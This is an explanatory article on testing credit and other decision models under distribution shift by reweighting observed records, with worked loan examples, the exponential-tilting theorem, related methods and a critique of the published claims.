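# Reweighting observed data to test how a deployed decision model holds up under distribution shift

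## What the test does and why it is proposed

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which patient a nurse should see first. Before a model goes into use, its developers normally test it on records they kept back from training. That test is informative as long as the people the model is later used on resemble the people in those records, but often they don't. For example, a lender may start advertising in a new region, or a recession may change who applies for credit. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data a model is tested on and the data it is used on.

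An analyst can test a model under a shift that has not happened yet by reweighting the test records. The analyst leaves every record as it is, counts some for more and others for less until the sample resembles the changed population, and recomputes the model's decisions and errors from the weighted sample. The changed population, which the analyst states in advance ("twice as many heavily indebted applicants"), is the stress. Developers also reweight training data to build a better model for a new population, but in this test the model stays fixed and only the composition of the sample changes.

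### A loan model under stress

For example, a lender might have records of 100 past applicants. Each record contains inputs describing the applicant, such as a debt band from 0 (lowest) to 2 (highest), along with the decision made by the lender's model and the true outcome. For simplicity, this example assumes the lender knows whether all 100 could repay. A decision is wrong if the model approves someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid.

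To turn this into a number, the analyst needs a loss, meaning a score for each record that is higher the worse the decision was. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. (A lender who fears defaults more than lost business could score them higher. The method works the same way.)

| Debt band | Applicants | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Approvals | Approval rate |
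| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 45 | 90% |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 18 | 60% |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 11 | 11% | 67 | 67% |

Now let the share of band 2 double, from 20% to 40%, and let the other two bands shrink in proportion, to 37.5% and 22.5%. In terms of weights, each record in band 2 counts as two people and each of the others as three quarters of a person, so the weights still add up to 100. The new error rate is

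0.375 × 4% + 0.225 × 10% + 0.40 × 30% = 15.75%,

and the same sum with approval rates gives 55.25%. So the lender learns that this change in its applicants would raise errors by 4.75 percentage points and cut approvals by 11.75. It collected no new data and did not run the model again, since the 100 stored decisions were enough.

When the weights average 1, the stressed error rate is the sum of each record's weight times its loss, divided by the number of records. To calculate the stressed approval rate, the analyst replaces the loss with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The 11% headline figure depends heavily on the shares of the three bands. By changing those shares, the analyst can get any error rate between 4% and 30% without changing any decisions.

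### Which kind of shift the weights represent

The figure of 15.75% rests on the assumption that newcomers to band 2 behave like the 20 people already in it, so that the model's decisions on them are also wrong 30% of the time. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of shift by whether an assumption like this holds.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. For example, more people with high debts apply for loans, but a person with a given debt, income and payment history is as likely to repay as before. In a conditional shift, those probabilities change, as when interest rates rise and people who would have repaid last year now default, though their application forms look the same.

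The two kinds of change can raise the overall error rate by similar amounts, but they need different tests. Suppose the bands keep their original sizes, but higher interest rates push the error rate in band 2 from 30% to 45%. The lender then makes 2 + 3 + 9 = 14 wrong decisions per hundred. Reweighting the debt bands cannot represent this change, because all twenty records in band 2 get the same weight, and the six errors among them remain 30% of the band whatever that weight is. If band 2's share of the records also doubles, the true error rate is 21.75%, but the reweighted forecast is still 15.75%.

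In practice, the distinction between the two depends on what the lender records. If people in one industry lose their jobs and the application form does not include industry, a change in the mix of applicants will look like a conditional shift, with the same inputs but worse outcomes. An analyst can also impose a conditional shift by weighting records by outcome as well as inputs. In band 2, increasing the weight of the six wrong decisions by half and reducing the weight of the other fourteen to compensate gives the 45%. But the analyst then has to know beforehand which conditional shift to impose, and this cannot be learned from a stress on debt alone.

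### How far the stressed population lies from the original

Doubling band 2 does not determine how much each of the other bands shrinks. The example took the 20 points from bands 0 and 1 in proportion, but the lender could have taken them all from one band, which would have changed the answers somewhat.

| Source of the 20 points | Shares of bands 0, 1, 2 | Error rate | Approval rate | KL divergence |
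| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bands 0 and 1 in proportion | 37.5%, 22.5%, 40% | 15.75% | 55.25% | 0.105 |
| Band 0 only | 30%, 30%, 40% | 16.2% | 53% | 0.124 |
| Band 1 only | 50%, 10%, 40% | 15% | 59% | 0.167 |

The last column is one way to choose. A group of mathematicians and computer scientists in Toulouse, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, pick the population that satisfies the stress while lying as close as possible to the original data. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a population in groups, with shares q before the stress and p after it, the divergence is the sum over all groups of p × ln(p/q), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the first row of the table this comes to

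0.375 × ln 0.75 + 0.225 × ln 0.75 + 0.40 × ln 2 = −0.1079 − 0.0647 + 0.2773 = 0.1047,

or about 0.105. The proportional version has the smallest divergence of all the populations with 40% in band 2, not just of the three in the table. It keeps bands 0 and 1 in their old ratio of five to three, and any other split adds a divergence of its own within the remaining 60%.

KL divergence is the average evidence each applicant drawn from the stressed population gives for the new band shares over the old, on a logarithmic scale. The evidence comes from comparing how likely the applicant's band is under the new shares and under the old. At 0.105 per applicant, the evidence averages ten to one after about 22 applicants, so a lender with a few dozen applications a week would probably notice the shift within days.

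The measure is not symmetric. Exchanging the old and new shares gives 0.092 for the same two populations. It is also infinite if the stressed population contains a group that is missing from the data. The range of cases that occur in the data is called the data's support, and reweighting cannot produce cases outside it. For example, if the lender expects applicants in a debt band 3 but has never seen one, no weights will produce them.

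Bachoc and colleagues justify choosing the closest population by arguing that a model's domain of validity should stay close to the distribution it learned from. This is a reason to keep the stress modest, and the choice is also a convenient rule for filling in whatever the analyst left unstated. It is not a forecast, since real populations need not change by the smallest amount that fits the description. In the loan example, the choice makes little difference to errors (15% to 16.2%) and rather more to approvals (53% to 59%). When the stress is a new average, such as a higher mean debt, the same rule gives weights that grow exponentially with the stressed quantity, which is called exponential tilting.

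### Robustness, resilience and what regulators ask for

"Robustness" and "resilience" can both mean that a model holds up under changed conditions, and they are often confused. The model-validation toolbox PiML distinguishes them. The test described in PiML's *Robustness* adds small random noise to the inputs, runs the model on the altered records and scores the new outputs against the original outcomes, repeating the process ten times. It assumes that the noise does not change the true outcome. PiML's *Resilience* covers performance when the distribution of inputs changes, and the software offers four ways to select a difficult part of the test data for this purpose.

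In PiML's vocabulary, reweighting is a resilience test. It leaves an applicant's recorded debt unchanged and checks how the lender's model performs when similar applicants become more common. A robustness test changes the recorded debt slightly and checks whether the decision flips. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. If the lender's model used only the debt band, noise too small to move anyone into another band would change no decisions, but the doubling of band 2 would still raise the error rate to 15.75%.

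Other writers use "robustness" and "resilience" differently. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a review of the law and the technical literature, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note that machine-learning researchers often include distribution shift under "robustness", alongside noise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, uses "resilience" in its framework for examining banks' use of AI to mean a bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from a system's failures (OCC, 2026).

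The vocabulary matters because regulators use it too, though neither the US bank supervisors nor the EU prescribes reweighting. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or act on their own, but covers ordinary credit models. Under SR 26-2, testing "may include" trials on records from outside the training sample or from another period, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and data quality checks. The closest it comes to a population stress test is in monitoring, where banks evaluate whether a model performs as expected given potential changes in clients or market conditions, among other things. SR 11-7, preserved in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), went further and called for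 testing to cover extreme input values and scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations". SR 26-2 has no such wording and sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the same change to national banks, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. A wave of indebted applicants is neither an error nor a fault, and the article does not mention population change. The closest clause concerns feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but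 it covers systems that keep learning after release, not fixed models. Nolte and colleagues interpret the robustness requirement more broadly, as matching the technical sense of robustness, which includes shifts in the data. The phrase about consistent performance gives them some support, though they complain that the Act never defines it. The question is not urgent for lenders, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law.

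### The argument for reweighting

The case for the method comes largely from the Toulouse group. Its members started from the sensitivity analysis of computer simulations, in which engineers rerun a simulator with inputs from across their range to see which ones matter. They think this makes no sense for a trained model, because its inputs have to follow the distribution it learned from, so they reweight the observed data instead. They presented reweighting in the paper mainly as a way of explaining models. *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis*, a set of slides that Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2020) prepared for a research meeting, adds a second purpose, which is to quantify how robust the model is. The group also released a software package, ethik. Advocates tend to present the method's advantages together, but each is a separate claim that could fail even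 if the others hold.

The most straightforward reason for using the test is its speed. Finding the weights for a given stress means minimising one well-behaved (convex) function, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the number of records. Because the model's predictions are already on file, studying every variable in turn takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of variables. In the slides, 21 levels of stress on each of 1,000 variables, with 10,000 records, took 38.5 seconds. This estimate applies to stressing variables one at a time and does not cover moving several averages together, which the paper also allows.

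The strongest claim on the group's software page, the Toulouse Mathematics Institute's *Ethik AI*, is that the method "will only consider realistic scenarios, and will not build fake examples". Some other tests take each record and raise one variable step by step. Moving an applicant from debt band 0 to band 2 while leaving everything else alone may produce a person with heavy debts, large savings and a spotless payment history, of a kind the lender has never met. Bachoc and colleagues object that such tests ignore the correlations between variables and can produce outliers. Reweighting instead gives more weight to indebted applicants already in the data, and keeps their actual incomes and histories. This ensures that each record is real, but it doesn't ensure that the reweighted population is realistic, because the lender's 100 records would still be real if the analyst put 95% of the weight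 on band 2.

Another advantage of reweighting is that each record keeps its true outcome, so the analyst can compute the error rate under stress and the rates of particular errors, such as approvals that end in default. Invented applicants have never repaid or defaulted on a loan, so a test that uses them can show how the model's decisions change but not whether they are right, unless someone assumes an outcome, as PiML's noise test does. The reweighting test needs nothing from the model except its past decisions, which is why the 2020 slides recommend it for audits. An outside auditor of the lender could reproduce all the figures above from a file containing only each applicant's debt band, decision and outcome.

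The last claim is that the results explain how a shift affects decisions and risks. The test is meant to show which variables push a model towards one decision or the other, and which make it err more often as they rise or fall. In the loan example, the results do explain the overall effect of the shift. Approvals fall to 55.25%, errors rise to 15.75%, and the table of bands shows why. It is less clear that the results explain the model, because approvals would fall by the same 11.75 points if it ignored debt and decided on income alone, as long as its approval rates in the three bands were still 90%, 60% and 20%. A lender can still use the results to estimate how many applicants it will turn away next year, but it can't use them to tell a refused applicant whether debt was the reason.

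## Computing the weights for a chosen stress

An analyst often knows a stress only as an average. For example, a lender might expect debts to rise without knowing which applicants will become more common. In the loan data, debt bands 0, 1 and 2 hold 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants, so the mean band is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Suppose the lender wants to test its model at a mean band of 22/19, or about 1.158, chosen here to make the arithmetic come out evenly. All three populations in this table have that mean.

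| Shares of bands 0, 1, 2 | Error rate | Approval rate | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26%, 32%, 42% | 16.8% | 51.1% | 0.16 |
| 42%, 0%, 58% | 19.1% | 49.5% | 0.54 |
| 0%, 84%, 16% | 13.2% | 53.7% | 0.83 |

The bottom two rows are the extremes, so fixing the mean alone only limits the error rate to between 13.2% and 19.1%. This range assumes that everyone in a band gets the same weight. It could be wider if an analyst also gave more weight to the wrong decisions within each band, or to the right ones.

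The method picks the top row, which has the smallest divergence of all populations with this mean. A rise in average debt gives no reason to think that band 1 will empty out, as it does in the second row. Meucci (2008), in *Fully Flexible Views*, applies the same rule to financial markets on the grounds that the new distribution should meet the stated conditions without adding structure of its own. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, justify the rule statistically, since the smallest divergence also means the most even weights, which make estimates less erratic. But the Toulouse group acknowledges in its software documentation, Ethik AI's *How It Works*, that the smallest possible distance can still be large, and that certifying a model would require a limit on it.

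### The theorem

Suppose there are n records. The analyst chooses a function Φ that turns each record into a number, and a target t for the average of that number. In the loan example, Φ is the debt band and t is 1.158. The weights λ must average 1 and meet the target:

(1/n) × Σ λᵢΦᵢ = t,

where Σ means a sum over all the records. For weights that average 1, the KL divergence from the original data is (1/n) × Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under two conditions discussed below, exactly one set of weights meets the target at the smallest divergence:

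λᵢ = exp(ξΦᵢ) / Z(ξ), where Z(ξ) = (1/n) × Σ exp(ξΦᵢ).

This is exponential tilting. The number ξ (xi) is the strength of the tilt, and dividing by Z makes the weights average 1. A positive ξ favours records with a high Φ, a negative one favours records with a low Φ, and zero leaves the data unchanged. The correct ξ is the one that minimises

H(ξ) = ln Z(ξ) − ξt.

This function is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The analyst can also constrain k averages at once. Then Φ, ξ and t are lists of k numbers, and ξΦ is the sum of the k products. The search has k unknowns, however many records there are. For example, a lender with ten million applicants and a single target only has to solve for one number to get all ten million weights.

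The reweighted data contains the same records as the original data. Adding a new record would make the KL divergence infinite, and the formula never drops a record because an exponential is never zero. Ethik AI's documentation compares this to loading a die, which raises the average roll by making sixes more likely, not by repainting a six as a seven.

A record's weight depends only on its value of Φ, so if Φ depends only on the inputs, the tilt produces a covariate shift. The theorem also holds when Φ depends on the outcome, for instance to raise the overall default rate, and the tilt can then produce a conditional shift.

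The theorem also covers doubling band 2's share from 20% to 40%. Φ is 1 for applicants in band 2 and 0 for everyone else, and t is 0.4. The formula gives one weight for each value of Φ, so everyone outside band 2 gets the same weight and the other bands shrink by the same proportion.

### The loan weights by hand

The exponential form comes from a balancing argument. Moving two applicants out of band 1, one into band 0 and one into band 2, leaves the mean band unchanged. At the closest population, no small move of this kind, in either direction, reduces the divergence.

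Let w be a band's weight, meaning its new share divided by its old one. Adding a little to a band's share changes the divergence at the rate ln w + 1. The move adds one unit to each of the outer bands and removes two from the middle one, so at the closest population

ln w₀ − 2 ln w₁ + ln w₂ = 0, or w₁/w₀ = w₂/w₁.

Each step up in debt therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor r. The relative weights are 1, r and r², and the target determines r:

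(0.3r + 0.4r²) / (0.5 + 0.3r + 0.2r²) = 22/19.

This simplifies to 3.2r² − 0.9r − 11 = 0, whose positive solution is r = 2. In the theorem's notation, ξ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per band.

Multiplying the old shares by 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9. Dividing each by 1.9 gives new shares of 26.3%, 31.6% and 42.1%. Each applicant in band 0 has a weight of 0.53, each in band 1 a weight of 1.05, and each in band 2 a weight of 2.11.

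### The algorithm

Real data rarely give a quadratic equation with a neat solution, so a computer searches for ξ.

1. Calculate Φ for every record and choose the target t.
2. Check that the data can reach t.
3. Start at ξ = 0, where every weight is 1.
4. Calculate the weights from the formula, and then the weighted mean of Φ.
5. Subtract t from that mean. The difference is the slope of H at the current ξ, so a difference of zero means that the search is over.
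6. Otherwise adjust ξ and return to step 4.

Bachoc and colleagues recommend adjusting ξ with a method that uses the slope, but they don't specify which one. Newton's method is a common choice. It divides the gap from step 5 by the weighted variance of Φ (the curvature of H) and subtracts the result from ξ. For the lender, the first gap is 0.7 − 1.158 = −0.458 and the variance of the debt band is 0.61, so ξ goes from 0 to 0.751.

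| Round | ξ | Mean band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0.7000 |
| 1 | 0.7506 | 1.1955 |
| 2 | 0.6927 | 1.1576 |
| 3 | 0.6931 | 1.1579 |

After three rounds the search has found ln 2 to four decimal places.

The group's package differs from the paper in two small ways. Its weights sum to 1 instead of averaging 1, so the error rate is the sum of the weighted losses, without dividing by n. It also minimises the squared gap between the weighted mean and the target, whereas the paper minimises H. For a single variable, both methods give the same ξ, because the weighted mean always increases with ξ and so can equal the target at only one value of ξ.

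### Stressing several means, a variance or a correlation

To stress several means at once, the analyst lists the variables in Φ and gives each a target mean. The list can include variables whose means should stay the same. If indebted applicants tend to have low incomes and Φ contains only debt, raising the average debt will also lower the average income, because the tilt gives more weight to applicants who have both. The lender may want this, but if it wants the effect of debt at an unchanged average income, it adds income to Φ with its original mean as the target.

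To set a variance, Bachoc and colleagues constrain the mean of the variable and the mean of its square. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so with the mean held at m, a target of m² + v for the mean of the square gives a variance of v. Suppose the lender wants to test debts that are more spread out but no higher on average. It holds the mean band at 0.7 and raises the variance from 0.61 to 0.71. With only three bands, these two numbers fix the shares at 55%, 20% and 25%. The error rate rises from 11% to 11.7%.

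A stress on the variance also needs a constraint on the mean, which is easy to leave out. The mean squared distance from the original average equals the variance only if the average doesn't change. Ethik AI describes the variance as this quantity, which wrongly suggests that one target is enough. In the loan data, band 2 is further than band 0 from the original mean of 0.7, so a tilt on squared distance alone favours band 2. With a target of 0.71, the mean band rises to 0.79 and the error rate to 12.5%. More than half of the apparent effect of the spread then comes from higher debts. Meucci's formula for a stress on volatility also uses the original mean, so it gives the intended result only if another constraint keeps the mean fixed.

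Stressing a correlation works similarly, except that Φ now contains two variables and their product, and the two means stay fixed. Suppose another lender sorts 100 applicants by whether they have high debt and whether they have low income.

| | Original share | Stressed share | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 40% | 44% | 1.1 |
| High debt only | 20% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Low income only | 20% | 16% | 0.8 |
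| Both | 20% | 24% | 1.2 |

Both populations have the same rates of high debt and low income, 40% each, but the correlation between them rises from 0.17 to 0.33. A test like this could expose a model that works for people with only one of these problems but fails for people with both.

For yes-or-no variables like these, the mean determines the variance, so holding the means also holds the variances. For variables such as debt in euros, the same constraints set the covariance but not the correlation. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so to set it the analyst also has to hold both variances, for five constraints in all.

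### Which targets the data can reach

For a single mean, the target must lie strictly between the smallest and largest values in the data. The lender can target any mean band above 0 and below 2. No weights give a mean of 2.3, because no band in the data is above 2. For a target of exactly 2, the closest population has all its weight on band 2, but no finite ξ produces it. A solver given this target would keep raising ξ until it hit some internal limit.

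With several constraints, targets that are each reachable alone can be impossible to reach together. Each record is a point whose coordinates are its k values of Φ, and the target must lie inside the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For instance, the lender can have a mean band of 1.9 or a variance of 0.5, but not both, because a mean of 1.9 requires almost everyone to be in band 2 and limits the variance to at most 0.19.

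The theorem's other condition is that no constraint repeats another. If a lender constrains mean debt both in euros and in thousands of euros, the second constraint adds no information, and infinitely many values of ξ produce the same weights. A less obvious case is a stress on the variance of a yes-or-no variable with its mean held fixed. Coded as 0 and 1, the variable equals its own square, so fixing its mean also fixes its variance.

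Bachoc and colleagues report that the feasibility condition did not restrict them in any of their examples, which is unsurprising because they kept each mean between the variable's 5% and 95% quantiles, the values below which 5% and 95% of the records fall. In the package's tutorial on US census data, this allows mean ages from 19 to 63. But a feasible target can still be a poor choice. At a mean band of 1.9, for example, the lender's 20 applicants in band 2 would carry 91% of the weight.

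If a target lies outside the hull, Amoukou and colleagues move it to the nearest reachable point. This suits their aim of matching a new population's averages as closely as the old data allow. In a stress test, however, moving the target means testing a milder stress than the analyst chose, so it is better to report that the data cannot represent the chosen stress.

### Csiszár's projection and entropy pooling

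Bachoc and colleagues derive their theorem from results that the Hungarian mathematician Imre Csiszár published in 1975 and 1984. Csiszár studied the general problem of finding which of the probability distributions that satisfy some constraints has the smallest KL divergence from a given distribution. He called this distribution an I-projection, with "I" for information, by analogy with projecting a point perpendicularly onto a plane.

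The analogy goes further than one might expect, because a version of Pythagoras's theorem holds when the constraints are averages. If P is any population with the required mean, then

divergence of P from the data = divergence of P from the tilted population + divergence of the tilted population from the data.

For the population with shares of 42%, 0% and 58%, the identity gives 0.543 = 0.382 + 0.161. It holds because the logarithm of a tilted weight is ξ times the band minus a constant, so its average depends only on the mean band, which is the same for every population that meets the target. Since a divergence is never negative, the identity also proves that no population that meets the target is closer to the data than the tilted one.

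In finance the method is called entropy pooling, a name Meucci gave it in 2008, ten years before the Toulouse paper. A risk manager simulates many market scenarios and calculates what a portfolio would be worth in each. The manager then states "views", such as a rise in long-term interest rates relative to short-term ones, and the method finds new probabilities for the same scenarios. The manager doesn't have to price the securities again, which can take a lot of computing when they are complex. A lender can reuse stored decisions in the same way. Meucci's main example uses 100,000 scenarios, but the method solves for only as many unknowns as there are views. It is still in use, for instance in the portfolio software described in skfolio's *Entropy Pooling*.

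Two features of entropy pooling would also help someone testing a decision model. Meucci allows inequality constraints, so a lender could require a mean band of at least 1.158. If the data already satisfied this, the weights would all stay at 1. He also allows partial confidence, so an analyst who is 50% confident in a view averages the original and stressed weights. For the loan model, this gives an error rate of 13.9%, halfway between 11% and 16.8%.

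Some stresses don't fit the basic method, such as those on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The method needs each constraint to apply to a weighted sum of quantities fixed in advance, but the set of worst cases changes with the weights. *Fully flexible extreme views* (Meucci, Ardia and Keel, 2011) handles such stresses with a recursive algorithm.

### Constraining quantiles instead of means

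A mean can be a bad way to describe a stress if a few records are extreme. Suppose 99 applicants owe less than 40,000 euros each and one owes a million. The lender asks for average debt to rise by 10,000 euros. In the closest reweighted population that meets this target, the increase comes almost entirely from doubling the weight of the applicant who owes a million, while every other weight changes by about 2% or less. The average rises as requested, but the distribution of debt among the other 99 applicants barely changes.

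A stress on the median avoids this, and KL divergence can handle it. Requiring a median debt of at least 25,000 euros, for example, means that people who owe less than that can have at most half of the total weight, which is an ordinary constraint on a weighted sum. In Meucci's example, an analyst wants the median size of Microsoft's daily price change to be at least a value that 60% of scenarios fall below. The scenarios below that value must drop from 60% of the weight to 50%, so their weights are multiplied by 0.83 and the others by 1.25. The drawback is that the weights jump at the threshold, so a scenario just above it gains as much weight as the most extreme one.

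Gamboa and Loubes of the Toulouse group later worked with other colleagues on an approach that changes the records' values instead of their weights. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2022) also sets targets for quantiles, but it measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one example, an economy's median wage falls from $2,000 to $1,800. The closest solution changes every wage between those amounts to exactly $1,800 and leaves the rest unchanged. This creates a cluster at $1,800 and a gap above it, so the paper also offers a smoothed version built from polynomials that never decrease.

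This approach works even for heavy-tailed distributions that have no mean, because every distribution has quantiles. It can also move values beyond the range of the data, which reweighting cannot do. In a flood model, for example, Il Idrissi and colleagues widen the range of a riverbed's roughness coefficient from 20–50 to 5–65. Because the changes preserve the order of the records on each variable, they leave rank correlations unchanged, whereas an exponential tilt can alter them.

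Once records are moved, they are no longer observations, so nobody knows their true outcomes. Il Idrissi and colleagues acknowledge this in a test of a neural network that predicts whether sound waves will put out a fire. They shift the 80% quantile of airflow from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5, and count how many predictions flip. More flip as the shift grows, but they can't tell how many of the new predictions are wrong. The moved records can also be unrealistic even when rank correlations are unchanged, because the test changes the airflow but not the sound level measured in the same experiment.

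*Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (Pesenti, 2021) combines the two approaches. The method finds the closest distribution of a single quantity by Wasserstein distance, then converts it into new weights for the original simulated scenarios. This allows a wider choice of stresses than KL divergence does, including stresses on many risk measures built from averages of quantiles, and it leaves every scenario intact. But because the method reweights the original scenarios, it again cannot go beyond their range.

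## Reading the effect on decisions and errors

Once every record has a weight, the analyst can recompute any figure that summarises the model's decisions. The loan example used the approval rate and the error rate. The error rate combines approvals of people who default with refusals of people who would have repaid, and a lender will usually want to see these separately.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the lender's 100 decisions break down as follows.

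| Debt band | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| All | 63 | 4 | 7 | 26 |

The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers that the model approves, here 63 out of 70, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers that it approves, here 4 out of 30, or 13.3%. Under a stress, the analyst adds up weights instead of counting people:

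false positive rate = total weight of approved bad borrowers / total weight of all bad borrowers.

If band 2's share of applicants doubles, each of its records gets a weight of 2 and every other record gets 0.75. The total weight is then 4.25 for approved bad borrowers and 37.5 for all bad borrowers, so the false positive rate falls to 11.3%. The true positive rate also falls, to 81.6%. Nearly all the extra errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, which rise from 7 per hundred applicants to 11.5.

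Bachoc and colleagues print a formula for the false positive rate that divides by the total weight of all approvals, so it actually gives the false discovery rate. That rate is also useful, but it measures the share of approved loans that go bad, not the share of bad borrowers who are approved. In the example it rises from 6.0% to 7.7% under the same stress that lowers the false positive rate. A lender who programmed the printed formula would conclude that the model had become worse at stopping bad borrowers, when it now stops a larger share of them.

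The paper also plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate and calls the result a ROC curve. Each point shows a different stress at a fixed cut-off, whereas an ordinary ROC curve varies the cut-off for a positive decision. The curves for all variables therefore cross at the point for the unstressed population.

For a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, the group computes three figures:

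- the weighted mean of the predictions, M = (1/n) × Σ λᵢf(xᵢ)
- their weighted variance, (1/n) × Σ λᵢ(f(xᵢ) − M)²
- the root mean square error, √[(1/n) × Σ λᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²], where yᵢ is the true value.

Only the third figure measures error. The variance, which Bachoc and colleagues treat as a sign of the model's stability, also rises when the stressed population contains a wider mix of houses, even if every prediction is exact.

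### A common scale for stresses

A response curve plots one of these figures against the strength of a stress. To put several variables on one chart, the analyst needs a scale that works for both years of age and dollars of capital gains. Bachoc and colleagues use a number τ (tau) that runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the variable keeps its original mean, at −1 the mean moves down to the 5% quantile, and at 1 it moves up to the 95% quantile. In between, the target moves in proportion:

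- for τ above 0, target = mean + τ × (95% quantile − mean)
- for τ below 0, target = mean + τ × (mean − 5% quantile).

In the census data that comes with the group's package, the mean age is 38.5 and the two quantiles are 19 and 63, so a τ of 0.5 corresponds to an average age of about 51 and a τ of −0.5 to about 29.

Values of τ of equal size can change the data by different amounts. In the loan data, the stress that raised the mean debt band from 0.7 to 1.158 has a τ of 0.35 and a KL divergence of 0.16. At a τ of −0.35, the mean band is 0.45 and the divergence is only 0.05. The top of the τ scale can't be reached in this data, because the 95% quantile is band 2, the highest band present. The same is true of any yes-or-no variable if more than 5% of the records have a yes.

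Unlike a single importance score, a curve can show different effects on the two sides of τ = 0. Bachoc and colleagues tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 506 records of Boston house prices. Moving the average number of rooms from τ = 0 to 0.5 raised the mean predicted price by $6,800, but moving it from −0.5 to 0 raised the price by only $3,000.

### The Adult Income curves

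The group's main demonstration used Adult Income, a common benchmark of about 32,000 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The group used 25,600 records to train a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It then used the other 6,400 records to stress five numeric variables, one at a time, at 21 values of τ.

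In all three models, the share of people predicted to have a high income rose clearly with education. It also rose with age, but levelled off above a τ of about 0.25. The paper gives this point as 34 years old, which must be a slip, since any positive τ means an average age above the original 38.5. By the package's figures, a τ of 0.25 corresponds to an average age of about 45.

Errors rose most when reweighting shifted the data toward more education or longer weekly working hours, especially hours. Bachoc and colleagues suggest that high earners usually work long hours, but many people who work long hours do not earn much, so high earners are hard to identify in a population where long hours are common.

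Ethik AI later published exact figures for age, using LightGBM, another model built from trees.

| Mean age | Average predicted chance of a high income | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 15.6% | 91.4% |
| 45 | 27.2% | 86.6% |

Hardly anyone in the youngest population earns $50,000, so if the predicted chances are roughly right, a rule that predicted "no" for everyone would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The lower error for young people therefore doesn't show that the model is better at identifying high earners among them. An error curve is easier to interpret next to the curve for that rule, or next to the true and false positive rates.

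### The digit experiment

The same paper applied the method to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using a neural network that classified more than 99% of the 10,000 test images correctly. It treated each of the 784 pixels as a variable, stressed its brightness to τ = −1 and τ = 1, and recorded how the share of images classified as each digit changed between the two. A value of 0.15 for a pixel and a digit means that the network chose that digit 15 percentage points more often at τ = 1, where the pixel was bright, than at τ = −1.

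Plotting these values gives ten maps, one per digit. Bachoc and colleagues concluded from them that the network recognises a 6 more by its lower part than by its top stroke, which a 5 also has, and a 9 by the join between the ring and the tail.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The network is almost always right, so an analyst could draw almost the same maps from the true labels alone. The maps show where people put ink when they write a 6, and any accurate classifier would produce similar ones, whichever pixels it used.

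### A curve for a variable that the model ignores

The problem with the digit maps is general. If inputs are correlated, an analyst can't infer from decision curves which ones to raise or lower to get a different decision, although Bachoc and colleagues say the curves show this.

The second lender from the discussion of correlations sorts applicants by high debt and low income. Suppose its model refuses everyone with a low income and approves everyone else, regardless of debt. If the analyst raises the share of applicants with high debt from 40% to 60%, each of them gets a weight of 1.5 and each of the others gets a weight of two thirds.

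| Applicants | Decision | Original share | Stressed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Approve | 40% | 26.7% |
| High debt only | Approve | 20% | 30% |
| Low income only | Refuse | 20% | 13.3% |
| Both | Refuse | 20% | 30% |

Approvals fall from 60% to 56.7%. The curve for debt slopes down from 66.7% when nobody has high debt to 50% when everybody does, because indebted applicants are more likely to have low incomes, and giving them more weight also raises the share of low incomes. The curve is a correct forecast if new indebted applicants resemble the old ones, but a refused applicant who paid off a debt would still be refused.

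The analyst can expose this by adding a constraint that keeps low incomes at 40%. Approvals then stay at 60% whatever happens to debt. The check works perfectly here because the decision depends on one yes-or-no variable whose share the constraint fixes. For a model with fifty inputs, the analyst would have to fix many averages at once, and fixing average income doesn't fix the share of people below an income cut-off.

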